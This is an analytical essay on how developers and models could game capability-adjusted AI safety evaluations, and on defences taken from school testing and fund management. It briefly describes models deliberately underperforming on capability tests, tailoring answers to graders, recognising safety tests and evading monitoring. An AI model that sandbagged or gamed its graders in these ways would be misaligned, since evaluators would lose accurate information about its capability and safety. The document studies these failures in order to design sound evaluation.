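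But supporters of OpenAI's proposal also think perplexity is easy to game. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing that letter. An auditor would notice this at once, but subtler versions would be harder to find. Some cases might be ambiguous, since a developer could adopt a new training objective for good reasons and worsen its model's perplexity as a side effect. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit run by a reasonable third party, because they expect outsiders to notice flagrant gaming and improve the rules.

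Another of Kaplan's objections is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技 gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost equal | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable. The dispute was about such limits, but a safety score that used loss to adjust for capability would have the same error. If safety rose with capability, the evaluator would expect GPT-4.5 to be safer than o3. Developers could improve their adjusted scores without hiding anything, by spending less on pretraining and more on reinforcement learning.

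Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would encourage this shift, and he thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk that models will depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The o3 experiment supports the concern, since the grader's influence grew during reinforcement learning. A baseline built on loss could therefore give overly favorable scores to some of the models whose safety results most need checking.

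Alongside loss, Kaplan proposes tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Using several measures would make it harder to understate capability consistently, but a model could also underperform on tests of these abilities.

### Variants, settings and reference models

A developer can also benefit from luck by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that some developers could do this on LMArena, the user-voting site then called Chatbot Arena, by testing variants privately and deciding afterwards which one to publish. In a simulation, a weaker family of models that tested several variants this way outranked a stronger family with a single entry.

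The practice would be especially effective with adjusted scores, because subtraction makes them noisier. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, residuals had an SD of 6 points and the error in each had an SD of 3.6. If ten variants are equally good and their errors are independent, the luckiest will score about 1.54 error SDs above its true value, which is 5.5 points, or 0.9 of the residuals' SD. The same choice among raw safety scores would gain only about half an SD. The gain would be smaller if all the variants answered the same questions, because their errors would be partly shared.

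A developer that reports its own results could also use different settings for the two tests. It might give the model little time to reason on the capability test and add strict safety instructions for the safety test. The residual would then be calculated from scores for two different versions of the product.

The score also depends on which scoring rule the evaluator chooses. On InjecAgent, the model Command-R scores 17% if the evaluator counts only valid replies, but 42% if invalid replies count as safe.

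The choice of measure can reverse a test's apparent relation to other behaviour, so someone who wanted to promote or dismiss the test could choose the measure that suited their case. After adjustment for capability, R-Judge scores for 18 models correlated with avoiding blackmail and leaking at +0.41 when the score counted only safe records correctly recognised, +0.19 when it was balanced accuracy, and −0.46 when it counted only unsafe records caught.

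Developers might also influence which models are in the comparison, much as funds choose a benchmark index that did badly. Suppose the developer of model B in the earlier table releases another model with a capability of 0 and a safety result of 50. The fitted line falls by 6.25 points, and B's residual rises from +5 to +11.25. In a pool of 40, a new model 25 points below the line would lower the average prediction by only about 0.6 points, so this is mainly a problem for small pools.

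### Failures too rare for a test to catch

Funds that sell insurance against market crashes look skilled until a crash comes. Similarly, a model could pass every common safety test and still, rarely, do something disastrous. If each trial fails independently with probability f, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ.

| True failure rate | No failure in 100 trials | No failure in 3,000 trials | No failure in 30,000 trials |
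|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 74% | 5% |

The audit's blackmail and leaking measure used 100 decisions per model. A model with no failures in 100 decisions could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. Such a test can identify models that often behave badly, but it provides almost no information about a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses, which would be 100 times a day for a model used a million times daily.

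Even when a rare failure appears, it barely changes an average score. One failure in 10,000 trials lowers a 100-point score by 0.01 points, whether the model gave a rude answer or helped someone cause a disaster, and adjusting for capability does not change this.

The table may also be too optimistic, because failures need not be independent. A model may fail only in circumstances that the tests omit. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model that pursues a grader's approval may generalise badly when the grader is absent or flawed. In that case, thousands more ordinary test questions would not help.

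Searching for dangerous situations would be more efficient than running more ordinary trials. If testers can find circumstances in which a failure is 100 times as common, 300 trials there are as informative as 30,000 ordinary ones. With permission to retrain a model, they could also change what it believes about its grader, as in the o3 experiment. Records of real use cover far more situations than any test, but they reveal a failure only after it has happened. Examining the training data and reward rules might reveal a problem earlier, much as disclosing a fund's positions can show, before a crash, that the fund has sold insurance against one.

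### Defences from schools and finance

The proposed remedy for funds that switch indexes was to judge each year's return by the index named at the time. An AI evaluator could likewise fix the baseline before seeing any results by announcing the capability tests, reference models, settings and treatment of invalid replies. It would also use the same version of each model for the capability and safety tests. These steps would stop developers from choosing favourable rules afterwards or shifting the baseline by adding models. A model could still underperform on the capability tests, and announcing them would show developers which results mattered.

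A fixed baseline also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of data from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. If scores on capability tests improved as fast, a line fitted to the models of 2025 would soon have to predict safety for models far more capable than those it was fitted to. Evaluators could update the line on a published schedule, so that developers could not request a change when it suited them.

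Outside testing worked well in Chicago and probably in England's primary schools. For AI models, it would prevent developers from editing results or using mismatched settings. But developers used LMArena, an outside tester, to select their best variants, so independence is not enough. The tester would also have to disclose every variant it scored, or at least how many. Outside testing would do little about models that tailor their answers to graders, because they can do the same with an outside grader.

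Larsen and colleagues want auditors to have much deeper access, so that they can read the pretraining code and data and perhaps train a model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. Such access is the strongest defence against an understated baseline, though developers would have to trust the auditors with valuable secrets. Neither Pachocki's proposal nor the later post by Altman and Brockman says who would do this work.

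Keeping test items secret prevents developers from training on the questions. *How to game the METR plot* criticises a well-known measure of capability, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. The leading models' scores in 2025 fell between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics were public, so a developer could raise its score by training on similar work, sometimes without meaning to. Keeping the topics secret and adding many more tasks would both help.

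Keeping the test questions secret does not stop a model from recognising that it is taking a safety test, or from always answering "unsafe", which works without knowledge of the questions. Secrecy also makes scores harder to check, which was the teachers' complaint in Houston. Evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing the questions after each round and writing new ones.

Penalties for rare severe failures are the hardest defence to design. To make a risky shortcut unprofitable, the penalty must satisfy

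penalty > gain from the shortcut ÷ increase in the chance of a penalised failure

Suppose a developer saves $10 million by skipping some safety work, which raises the chance of a severe failure from 0.5% to 2%. To deter this, the penalty for a severe failure must be more than $10 million ÷ 0.015, or about $670 million. If outsiders would detect only half of such failures, the penalty must be twice as large.

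In finance, a penalty large enough to deter unskilled managers also left skilled managers with no reason to take the job. AI developers may be easier to deter, because large companies can pay more than an individual manager and careful work can make a failure less likely. But a severe failure could cause more damage than any company could pay for. A large penalty also gives developers a strong reason to conceal failures, so it would work only if others could find out about them, for example from customers' incident reports or from employees who are protected when they speak up.
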